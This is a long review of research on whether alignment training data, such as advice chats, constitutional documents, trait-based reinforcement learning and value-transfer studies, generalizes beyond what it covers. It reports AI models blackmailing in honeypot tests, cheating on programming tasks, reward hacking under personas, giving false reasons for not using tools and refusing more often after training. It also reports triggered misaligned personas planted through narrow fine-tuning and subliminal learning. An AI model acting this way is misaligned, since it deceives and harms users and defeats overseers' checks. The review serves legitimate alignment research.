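The most efficient dataset in the table, which Kutasov and colleagues call "difficult advice", contains no test-like scenarios. In this data, it is the user who faces the dilemma. One user is a security architect for a power grid who wants faster automatic defenses against ransomware. A rule requires human approval for any measure that affects more than 10% of the network, and the user asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests allowing automatic action only for measures that are easy to reverse.

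Three million tokens of this advice lowered misbehavior about as much as 85 million tokens of test-like data. This result is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that Claude failed in agentic work because its training chats lacked tools, since the advice chats also lacked tools and almost eliminated the failure. The old data must also have lacked something else, perhaps hard ethical choices with carefully reasoned answers. A coverage map with a dimension for tools would have shown the same gap in both datasets.

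The researchers built the advice data from a list of principles in Claude's constitution. For each principle, a model proposed several types of prompt, then a scenario for each type, and then a full prompt. Claude reviewed and rewrote the prompt, then answered it with part of the constitution in its instructions. A fresh copy of Claude then rewrote the answer to match the relevant section more closely.

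Skipping prompt rewriting raised the misbehavior rate only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. Skipping response rewriting raised it to 19%, close to the rate with no extra training. Both cases used the same kind of situations, drawn from the same principles, so counting situations or principles would not have revealed that response rewriting was the most important step. Rewriting could have changed several things about a response, including its reasons, tone and thoroughness, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

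The model trained on advice also did better outside the honeypots. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a broader range of misconduct, it had the best overall result, ahead of the models trained on the small and large sets of test-like data. Anthropic's released models followed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training data it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on test-like scenarios.

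Kutasov and colleagues report that, as of May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the original tests. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of generalization because its training included scenarios like the tests, but the scores of Opus 4.5 and later models are better evidence. *From 8B to Frontier*, an outside study of 22 models from nine developers, also found that this kind of misbehavior appears substantially reduced in the latest Anthropic and OpenAI models. But Anthropic later found other concerning behavior when it tested models in a broader range of simulated deployments.

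Google DeepMind has had similar success with advice. Its paper *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on chats in which a user asks for help with a dilemma and receives a single answer. The researchers chose four tests that differed from this data in known ways. In one, the model acted as a therapist while another model played a client with worsening delusions. Two gave the model tools and a reason to break rules, and the last used an auditor that adjusted its pressure over five turns. Training on the chats improved results on all four tests, though some gains were mild.

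The same project shows how a gap in the data can make values harder to measure accurately. The advice data contained no tool calls, and some early models got worse at using tools. A model that can no longer use a tool may give a false reason for not using it, which can look like a principled refusal to break a rule. Google DeepMind found that mixing in ordinary training data helped. The lack of tool calls affected the model's skills, even though its values carried over without them.

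### Stories and constitutional documents

The advice data still shows an assistant talking to a user. Synthetic document training moves further from the tests, because the documents don't have to contain an assistant's response at all. Kutasov and colleagues used documents about Claude's constitution as well as stories about admirable AIs. With a large set that emphasized stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (These figures cover only the blackmail test and start from a different model, so they are not comparable with the 22% and 1% above.)

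The stories did not mention blackmail or anything else in the honeypots. One set of about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) showed AIs with what the researchers describe as good mental health. The characters set boundaries, managed self-criticism and stayed calm in difficult conversations, and the narration described their thinking. Adding this set to the other documents reduced misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the psychological content mattered, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked.

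The researchers deliberately varied the documents. Claude listed about a hundred types, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and split them into several thousand subtypes, including a French podcast known for its skepticism about AI progress. The researchers believe the variety of formats helped. More text also helped, and the blackmail rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. However, the smaller datasets had somewhat different contents from the larger ones, so size may not explain the whole effect. A coverage map could count the formats, but it would describe only the documents, with no obvious connection to the situations the model later faces.

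Among models trained on different document sets, those that recalled more facts about the constitution also gave better answers to open-ended questions and blackmailed less often. This suggests that the training did more than teach models to recite the constitution.

The developers also checked whether the improvement survived later training. They prepared four versions of a small model, one with only general fine-tuning and three that had also trained on constitutional documents, and gave all four reinforcement learning meant to make them harmless. The versions that behaved better at the start kept their lead. This is encouraging, but the later training rewarded much the same values as the documents described, so the result doesn't show what would happen if later training ignored or opposed those values.

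### One subject or many?

None of these experiments compared data on a few subjects with data on many. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues), which OpenAI published in June 2026, came closer. The researchers defined 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction, and chose 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. A language model then wrote conversations that each tested one trait in one domain. A health conversation about truthfulness might include an unsupported medical claim, and an engineering conversation about planning for risks might involve a firmware update that could go wrong. The traits and domains form a coverage map with 180 cells, but the researchers used it to generate data, not to score it.

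They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded responses that showed the intended trait. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the usual data alone. On new conversations of the same kind, the average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607. The trait-trained model also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that other teams had built independently, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

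In another case, the model behaved better in a test of deceptive tool use, although the researchers had not specifically trained it for good behavior with tools. But its rate of misbehavior in that test fell only from 91.3% to 67.8%.

To test transfer between subjects, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with health conversations as the only replacement data. It beat its comparison model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and 14 of the gains were significant. On programming problems that it could solve only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. In the reverse experiment, they left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations.

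The health data covers one of the 12 domains, so it would score 8% on a map of them. Anyone relying on that score would have wrongly expected most of the benefit to be missing. But the experiment does not show that one domain works as well as 12, because the 89% (17 of 19) and the 83% (44 of 53) come from different sets of evaluations and can't be meaningfully compared. A fair test would train one model on health data and another on an equal amount of data from all 12 domains, then run the same evaluations on both.

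The transfer may also be narrower than the change of subject suggests. Lying about a diagnosis and cheating on a programming test share little vocabulary, but a general tendency toward honesty would prevent both. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this and include it in their hypothesis that a few broad tendencies drive many kinds of good behavior. They also found that models' scores on different alignment evaluations were weakly correlated. They drew their traits from recurring concerns in alignment research, and the evaluations test for many of the same concerns. The two experiments removed subjects, but a more demanding test would remove every conversation about honesty and then measure honesty.

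One control experiment kept coverage the same but changed the rewards. The researchers trained a model on the same trait conversations, rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while training with the original rewards significantly improved results on seven of them. The reward in reinforcement learning plays the same role as the written response in fine-tuning. In both OpenAI's study and Anthropic's, the same situations had very different effects depending on the behavior the developer reinforced.

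The trait-trained model was also more cautious. It refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model, and its refusal rate in everyday chats rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. When the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations. However, seven of those were the study's own trait tests, and several of the other gains were tiny, such as 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1 for a test of scheming. Refusal therefore doesn't explain the overall result, though it may account for much of the improvement on particular tests.

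The model also improved on 14 of the 16 evaluations based on real users' conversations, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognize tests. The average gain on these was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 for the full set.

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tried prompts that push a model toward bad behavior. When they told the comparison model to act as a careless medical adviser, its average score on health evaluations dropped from 0.395 to 0.144. The trait-trained model's score dropped from 0.455 to about 0.336. Instructions to be a careful adviser helped both models about equally, so the training had not simply made the model ignore its instructions.

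### Documents that made little difference

OpenAI had less success with synthetic document training. It used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026), an earlier academic project that studied whether writing about misbehaving AIs makes models misbehave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues wrote 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering an AI one good and one bad action. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, they generated thousands of documents about AIs in similar situations. The AIs chose well in one collection of documents and badly in another. The researchers generated no documents for the remaining questions, which they based on textbooks.

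Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Adding documents about good choices reduced the share of bad answers from 45% to 9% on the article questions and from 40% to 6% on the textbook questions. Adding documents about bad choices raised the share from 45% to 51% on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions. The benefit of the documents about good choices lasted through later training on chats and preferences, which included safety examples. The models were too weak for tests with tools, and the study did not use reinforcement learning.

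OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt to repeat this with a stronger model, similar in size to o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents (about 340 million tokens) and another on the same number of bad ones. A third copy received neither. They then trained all three to reason, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on subjects such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

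On the multiple-choice questions, the copy trained on good documents did best and the one trained on bad documents did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. In chat evaluations, these two copies usually behaved alike, differing clearly on only two of seven tests. On one of those two, the copy trained on bad documents behaved better. In tests where the model worked as an agent, the three copies did not differ significantly on average.

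Both document-trained copies did at least as well as the third copy on every chat test, and substantially better on two. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may have made alignment failures more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior from later reinforcement learning. If so, the topic of the documents mattered more in these tests than whether the AIs in them behaved well. That would support counting topics, but OpenAI did not test the explanation, which it could have done by training another copy on an equal amount of unrelated text.

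### Why did the two companies get different results?

The OpenAI and Anthropic results disagree less than they seem to. Blackmail was the other chat test on which OpenAI's two copies scored differently, and the good documents did help there. Anthropic's drop from 65% to 19% was also on a blackmail test. It is still unclear why Anthropic saw improvements on broader audits as well, while OpenAI saw none that depended on whether the documents were good or bad.

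The amount of text is unlikely to be the main reason. OpenAI suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, but Anthropic saw large effects with similar amounts, and some effect with only 14 million.

The content of the documents is a more plausible reason. Anthropic's documents discussed a whole constitution from many angles, while OpenAI's repeatedly described an AI choosing between two actions. OpenAI's documents also explained why the AI rejected the alternative, so the presence of reasons alone doesn't distinguish the two sets. Many of Anthropic's documents were about Claude by name, which might make it easier for a model called Claude to apply them to itself, but some of Anthropic's successful stories were about other AIs.

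Later training may also matter. After training on its documents, Anthropic trained on chats that included some safety data, and in one experiment it used reinforcement learning for harmlessness. Tice and colleagues also included safety examples. OpenAI left such examples out to isolate the effect of the documents. Perhaps documents give a model a tendency that later safety training strengthens and that fades during training on mathematics and code. Neither company has trained a model on the other's documents or repeated its experiment with the other's later training, so these explanations of the disagreement are all untested.

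Independent experiments give some support to the last one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained models on documents about the charter, then on example assignments in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. With ordinary fine-tuning, the documents made one model 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter when the charter and cost favored different crews. When they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning instead, the difference was only 8 points. In runs with written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

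The researchers also left a deliberate gap in the example assignments, which demonstrated only five of the charter's seven rules. The documents described all seven. Models learned the five demonstrated rules fully, with or without the documents. A model with about 110 billion parameters followed the other two rules 19% of the time without the documents and 53% with them. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the documents raised the rate from 26% to 37%. The gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two rules with general descriptions. In a second invented setting, a fictional programming language, models became less likely to follow undemonstrated rules as fine-tuning continued.

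This is the clearest evidence here that a gap in the examples can predict a gap in behavior. The result may apply best to arbitrary rules. Nobody could guess from five rules of an invented charter that a crew's registry rank breaks a tie, whereas a model that has learned to value honesty in medicine has some basis for being honest about code. Baines and colleagues caution that they trained only one model for most conditions, in a simple setting, and that leading developers may have better methods.

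When all 8,192 example assignments fit both motives, the larger model followed the charter in 90% of conflicts. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflicted and the job went to the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time, though in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. A developer whose coverage map had a dimension for whether the two motives conflict would have recorded this as better coverage, because the replacements filled an empty cell.

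## Does training on one value carry over to others?

A developer can score coverage by checking off the principles in a constitution that have examples in the training data. This score counts principles with examples as taught and the rest as untaught. The developer may also be tempted to merge principles that read alike, assuming that a model learns them together. The score would be misleading if training on one value also changed others, just as OpenAI's health-only training changed behavior in other subjects.

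### The effect of each value on the others

Liu and colleagues trained a separate copy of a model on each of the 49 values with enough public preference data, then measured how each copy's behavior changed on all 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The values include giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding padding, and refusing to help anyone get around constitutional limits on power.

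The researchers trained four base models from the Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using two methods. For preference optimization, they first taught each model to hold a conversation, using about 20,000 instructions that involved none of the values. They then trained a separate copy on each value's preference pairs. For supervised fine-tuning, they had a language model write 5,000 examples of each value and trained the base models on those.

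Each test scenario set two values against each other. In one, a gardener wants a clear yes or no on whether to prune roses before a frost, although the answer depends on local conditions. The 66 values form 2,145 pairs. The researchers dropped 116 pairs whose descriptions were too similar to conflict, generated 20 scenarios for each remaining pair, and kept the 11,188 scenarios that passed quality checks, or about 340 per value. Another language model rated how closely each action followed each value, and these ratings gave the tested model a score from 0 to 1 for every value.

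Let $a$ be a model's score on value $v_2$ before training on value $v_1$, and $a'$ its score afterward. The effect is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a, \\[2ex] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a. \end{cases}$$

If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.70, the effect is 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, because training has closed a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.15/0.60 = −0.25, because the model has lost a quarter of its original score. For each model and method, the effects form a table with one row for each of the 49 trained values and one column for each of the 66 tested values.

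Training on a value closed 26% to 42% of the gap for that value on average, depending on the model and method. It also changed other values considerably. With preference optimization on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average size of the effect, whether a gain or a loss, was 0.33 on the trained value and 0.18 on the others. The largest loss was −0.79. Training can therefore change a value a lot, for better or worse, even when the data has no examples of that value.

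Every scenario forces a choice between values, so when a model's score for one value rises, its score for another often falls. The table therefore shows which values a model prioritizes. A model whose honesty score falls might still be honest when honesty doesn't conflict with another value.

The effects were similar across models trained with the same method. Tables for these models had correlations of 0.87 to 0.94, so a developer could learn a lot from measuring transfer on a small model. Correlations between the two methods were only 0.58 to 0.69, but the methods also used different data, so the algorithm may not be the only reason for the difference.

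### Predicting transfer before training

Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these tables without training on the values. They measured the similarity of each pair of values in several ways and checked whether more similar pairs had more positive effects on each other.

Similarity between embeddings of the values' written descriptions barely predicted whether training on one value would carry over to another, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The same embedding tool did substantially better when the researchers gave it examples of answers that supported or opposed each value. The best methods used the model's internal activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes text, and reached a correlation of 0.45.

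One of these methods uses persona vectors. The researchers had the base model answer a set of prompts in ways that supported a value and in ways that opposed it. They averaged the activations for each kind of answer and subtracted the opposing average from the supporting one. The resulting vector represents acting on the value, and adding it to the activations while the model writes pushes the model toward that value. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in similar directions.

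Gradient directions use the same pairs of answers to estimate what training would do. For each pair, the researchers calculated which small change in the activations would best reduce the training error, then averaged these changes. This calculation is part of a normal training step, but it doesn't change the model.

No similarity measure could match the tables perfectly, because similarity is the same in both directions but transfer can differ. For example, training on honesty might improve humility more than training on humility improves honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest achievable correlation at 0.89 by averaging the effects in the two directions for each pair of values and comparing the result with the original table. This ceiling can be high even when transfer is far from symmetric. If $r$ is the correlation between effects in opposite directions, the ceiling is roughly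 $\sqrt{(1+r)/2}$, which is 0.71 even when $r$ is zero. A ceiling of 0.89 implies that $r$ is about 0.58.

A correlation of 0.45 is much better than 0.05, but it accounts for only about 20% of the variation in the ranking of effects. Using the actual preference pairs instead of the generic answers barely helped persona vectors and made gradient directions clearly worse. The researchers suggest that the generic answers show a sharper contrast between following a value and opposing it.

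The low figure for descriptions also may not apply to near-synonyms, where training on one value may well carry over to the other. The researchers had removed duplicates from their list of values, so few of the remaining descriptions are close paraphrases. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, found signs of this carry-over when they trained eight open models on 15 values. Models trained on creativity often expressed innovation, and models trained on justice often expressed fairness.

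Liu and colleagues also left out of their list principles that they could test only with tools or over several conversations. They left out principles about extreme risks because models refused to write the opposing examples. The table therefore provides no direct evidence about some of the values that matter most when a model works as an agent.

### How much depends on the trained value?

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with 24 traits, including cooperation, honesty and power-seeking. The researchers used three models and encouraged each trait in up to four ways: an instruction in the system prompt, eight examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning that rewarded the trait. Effects on other traits were typically about a quarter as large as the effect on the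 intended one. The researchers then compared several ways of predicting the side effects of fine-tuning.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with actual side effects |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on other models | 0.71 |
| Instructing the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| The average side effects of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | up to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on examples of no particular trait | 0.34 |
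| Correlations between similar traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |
| The effect in the opposite direction | 0.18 |

Claude Opus 5.5 saw the definitions, test questions and grading instructions for each trait, but no training results. Its forecasts were much better than those Liu and colleagues obtained from descriptions, which scored 0.05. The two studies used different traits and tests, but this suggests that a capable reader can extract more from written material than an embedding captures. A developer who still wants to group principles by reading them should at least read their test questions as well as their names.

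The prediction based on average side effects was more accurate than every forecast based on what the traits mean, even though it ignores which trait the researchers trained. Much of the change apparently comes from fine-tuning on any data. In one Qwen model, the average change had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between that model and its base version, as if fine-tuning were partly undoing the original post-training. The model refused fewer harmful requests and showed less care for users. If Liu and colleagues' tables contain a similar shared effect, no measure of similarity between values could predict it.

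Hunter and colleagues also found much less symmetry after fine-tuning than Liu and colleagues' ceiling implies, although symmetry was 0.56 with reinforcement learning. They ran each combination only once. Their examples of one trait also inevitably contained traces of others, so some apparent transfer may be ordinary learning from those traces.

### Side effects of good values

Some side effects were the opposite of what a trait's name suggests. Fine-tuning on cooperation raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62, on a scale where 1 is about one standard deviation. It also lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each.

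In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) studied a single trait, warmth, in more depth. They rewrote chatbot responses from real conversations to sound warmer while trying to preserve the content, and fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations. They then asked the models questions about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

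The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Warm models were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's false belief. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, only the smallest model got noticeably worse, and the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

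Ibrahim and colleagues also retrained three of the models on the same conversations with cold, direct responses. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the problem. A score based only on situations would again be the same for both datasets.

In Arora and colleagues' study, models trained on any of the 15 values used more empathetic and validating language. Training on most of the positive values, such as honesty and empathy, made models refuse more harmful requests. Training on creativity made them refuse fewer, with a larger drop than training on deception or violence. The models were also instructed to express the value they were trained on, so training was not the only cause of these results.

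One possible explanation for why values tend to move together is that models don't fully separate different kinds of goodness. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that models' judgments of grammatical and economic value reflected moral content too strongly, equally so in models with and without post-training. The researchers suspect this comes from the many meanings of words like "good" in pretraining text. However, this wouldn't explain why cooperation and kindness moved apart.

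### Examples that don't teach their value

A model can fail to learn a principle even when its training data contains plenty of examples of it. In one Qwen model, Hunter and colleagues' 50 examples did not noticeably raise five of the 24 traits, including agreeableness and care for the user, though a checklist would have marked all five as covered.

Training on more examples of a value doesn't necessarily make a model express it more often. Arora and colleagues had about 3,600 preference pairs for justice and 15,800 for curiosity. At their standard settings, justice appeared in about 50% of the trained models' responses and curiosity in 14%. The comparison somewhat favors justice, because the test prompts concerned political issues, where justice comes up naturally. The curiosity data was also less reliable: human annotators confirmed 54% of the curiosity labels they checked, compared with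 79% for justice.

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked whether Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models gave supportive, neutral or opposed answers to 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration. Training on two popular preference datasets barely changed the models' positions. In most pairs, the preferred and rejected responses took similar positions and differed mainly in style, so the data provided little signal to shift the models' positions.

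The researchers then wrote new pairs in which one response supported a position and the other opposed it. Training on these pairs did change the models, but how much depended on the algorithm. When the supportive response was preferred, direct preference optimization, the method Liu and colleagues used, raised one model's support on immigration by 53 percentage points. Proximal policy optimization, an older method that penalizes departures from the starting model, left support unchanged.

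A coverage metric for preference data should count a pair of responses toward a value only if the two clearly differ on that value, as Liu and colleagues did. But even then, the score would be the same whichever algorithm the developer used.

### When do models acquire their values?

In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning had the largest effect. A Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real chats, became much more neutral on immigration, mostly in the first tenth of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, became more supportive of immigration. Both shifts matched the data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples were supportive. Neither dataset's creators set out to teach political views.

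Google DeepMind researchers similarly found that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seemed to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with reinforcement learning contributing little. They caution against assuming this holds for other model families.

Preference optimization mattered more for Olmo 3. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a 2026 study by Sun, Conmy and Engels, used about 44,000 questions to rank 265 values at each stage of the 7-billion-parameter model's training. Values related to safety rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell during preference optimization. Reinforcement learning had little effect, probably because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

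Reinforcement learning can change a model's values when the rewards depend on them, as OpenAI's training on beneficial traits showed. The effect of any training stage on a value probably depends mainly on whether its training signal distinguishes acting on the value from ignoring it.

Later training can also weaken values that a model has learned. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) started with models that had learned compassion for animals during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. Further training on helpfulness reduced this compassion, while training on code preserved it. The result held across two datasets, two training methods, and every language the researchers tested. The compassion data would have the same coverage score in both cases, so a developer would also need to consider all the later data.

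Sun and colleagues also tried to predict value changes from the data. For each preference pair, they compared the activations for the preferred and rejected responses, averaged the differences over the dataset, and measured how closely the average matched each value's direction. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* reports a correlation of 0.74 between this measure and the value changes during Olmo 3's preference optimization. This is the strongest result here for a prediction based only on a dataset and the model before training.

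Results across other models and datasets were weaker, and Sun and colleagues call their overall findings somewhat inconclusive. Many values rise and fall with a model's general tendency to refuse requests, so a method that detects only that tendency can appear to predict dozens of values. Averaging also hides rare examples. The predictions were about the same with only 1% of a dataset, which suggests that the method would miss a small group of unusual cases. The experiment on trading voyages showed that such cases can matter a great deal.

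### Counting by learned behavior

If descriptions are a poor guide, a developer could instead group values by how models represent them. Liu and colleagues did this with ValueMap, which clusters values by their persona vectors. They applied it to 266 values that earlier researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. The four resulting clusters concern emotional support and healthy relationships, rigorous work, the long-term welfare of society, and professional and intellectual integrity.

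The researchers checked the clusters by testing whether values in the same cluster had similar side effects in the training experiments. They scored each set of categories by how far it beat random groupings of the same sizes, in standard deviations. ValueMap scored 2.61, compared with 0.95 for a taxonomy based on descriptions and 1.62 for one based on theories of human values. But clusters built from a different model agreed only modestly with the originals, scoring 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A developer who used the clusters as cells in a coverage metric could therefore get a different score by changing the model that defined them.

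Hunter and colleagues found three groups of traits that were much more stable across their models. One group included cooperation, honesty and rule-based ethics, while another included agreeableness and care for the user. These groupings fit the side effects of cooperation training better than the everyday meanings of the words do.

A developer could avoid fixed clusters by giving partial credit. Let $V$ be the full list of values, $T$ the values with training examples, and $s(i,j)$ the similarity of two persona vectors. A behavioral coverage score could be

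$$C = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{j \in V} \max_{i \in T} s(i,j).$$

This score is facility location applied to values, divided by the number of values. Each of the 49 values that Liu and colleagues trained would count as 1. If the other 17 had an average best match of 0.5, the score would be 57.5/66, or 87%, while a simple checklist would give 49/66, or 74%.

Liu and colleagues did not test this or any other coverage metric, and the formula has obvious weaknesses. It counts only the most helpful trained value, so a value that gains from one trained value and loses more from another would still look covered. It also depends on similarities that predict only part of the transfer. Calculating it requires running the base model, so an auditor could not do so from the data alone.

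More coverage of this kind may also have drawbacks. Liu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 64 alignment targets, each with six values and 2,000 examples per value. They defined a target's coherence as the average similarity between its values, and chose targets that ranged from very coherent to very mixed.

To test how firmly each model held its values, the researchers inserted into the conversation a response that violated the model's target, as if the model had written it, and had the user reply "Tell me more." They counted how often models that had originally followed their target returned to it. Models with more coherent targets returned more often. The correlation was 0.43 when the researchers measured coherence with persona vectors and 0.12 (not statistically significant) when they used descriptions. Two other measures of robustness gave similar results.

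With 64 targets, the 95% interval for the correlation of 0.43 runs from about 0.21 to 0.61, so the relationship is probably real but could be weak. A checklist would give all 64 targets the same score, because each has examples of exactly six values. A metric that rewarded variety among the values would tend to favor the less robust models. Those models may still behave well in a wider range of situations, which this experiment did not measure.

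## Can well-covered data teach unintended behavior?

A dataset can contain careful examples of every value on a developer's list and still change a model in ways the developer didn't intend. A coverage score describes what the examples are about. Training makes the responses in those examples more likely, and a model can achieve this by learning anything the responses have in common, including their style, the kind of character who would write them, and statistical patterns that no reader would notice. Adding a category for such a hidden pattern to a coverage map is much harder than adding one that the developer forgot, such as tools.

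Training on a good value such as warmth can have unwanted side effects too, but a developer would at least know to check the trained model's values. Most of the data in this section is about subjects such as code, birds and business, which a developer might not treat as alignment data.

### Insecure code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which an assistant always answered programming requests with insecure code. The users had not asked for security flaws, and the assistant did not mention them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behavior produces worse behavior across many subjects.

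Two control datasets helped identify the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and training on it did not cause broad misalignment. The other kept the assistant's insecure responses unchanged but had the users ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Training on it did not seem to cause broad misalignment either. Betley and colleagues suggested that the model learns from what the code implies about the assistant. An assistant that hides flaws in a user's code probably has bad intentions, while one that supplies them for a class does not.

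Later work weakened the classroom result. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on the classroom data and asked them eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4.1 almost never gave a misaligned answer to the plain questions, but when the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. After training on secure code, the rate stayed near zero with or without the note. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3% with the note, so the effect depends on the model as well as the data.

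A coverage map organized by task would put all three datasets in the same cell. A finer map could separate classroom requests from ordinary ones, but counting filled cells still would not show which dataset to avoid.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that training on insecure code erodes a model's earlier alignment training. This would fit Hunter and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on almost any trait partly undid one model's post-training. But if fine-tuning on code were enough to cause the erosion, the secure code should have caused it too. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why a model would behave well until someone mentions a class. These results fit better with the model learning a character and associating it with certain contexts, though both processes could be at work.

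### Clues to a character

In another study, Betley and colleagues trained a model on outdated bird names, and it began to act as if it lived in the nineteenth century. The data didn't mention the date, but a nineteenth-century writer is more likely than a modern one to use those names. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) count six datasets from that study that had unexpected effects like this, including a political slant.

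In a more troubling case from the same study, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 examples made up about 3% of the data, and all used an unusual answer format. Without that format, the trained model called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. With it, the model identified as Hitler 31% of the time in Dubiński and colleagues' tests, and 11% of its answers to the eight general questions were misaligned.

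Many people like Wagner, so no single answer gives the character away. The evidence is in the combination. Let $h$ be the hidden character, $a$ the usual assistant, and $y_i$ the answer to question $x_i$ in dataset $D$. A statistician comparing the two would calculate

$$\frac{P(h \mid D)}{P(a \mid D)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(a)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, h)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, a)}.$$

If each answer is three times as likely to come from the hidden character as from someone else, one answer is weak evidence, but 13 of them multiply the odds that the character is the source by about 1.6 million. Models don't literally perform this calculation, but it explains why checking examples one at a time can fail. A coverage metric has the same weakness, because it assigns each example to a cell separately and then counts the cells.

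How far a learned character spreads also depends on the model's earlier training. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes models that learned behaviors such as reward hacking (exploiting loopholes in a task) under a prompt that gave them a persona. For a persona called "Competitor", the researchers measured how far the reward hacking stayed confined to that persona and got 34.6 points. When they first trained the model on 8,000 ordinary web texts to respond under the persona prompt as it would by default, the same reward-hacking training produced behavior that spread much more widely, and the measure fell to 2.0. They found broader generalization in all nine conditions they tried. A coverage score for the examples of the behavior would not have detected this difference, because the examples were the same with and without the earlier training.

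### Traits in unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that never mentions it. In a 2025 demonstration, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to display a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the teacher's output. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes chose cats. The study also used code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and some of its datasets transmitted misalignment instead of a favorite animal.

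This is the hardest case for a score based on reading the data. Number sequences would not fit any cell on a map of values. Examples from a well-behaved teacher and a misaligned one could also look equally diverse and harmless.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family through OpenAI's service, and also found it in a small Qwen model. Other researchers have found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the effect may matter less to developers who update all of a model's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its service fine-tunes models, so the explanation is hard to check for the GPT models.

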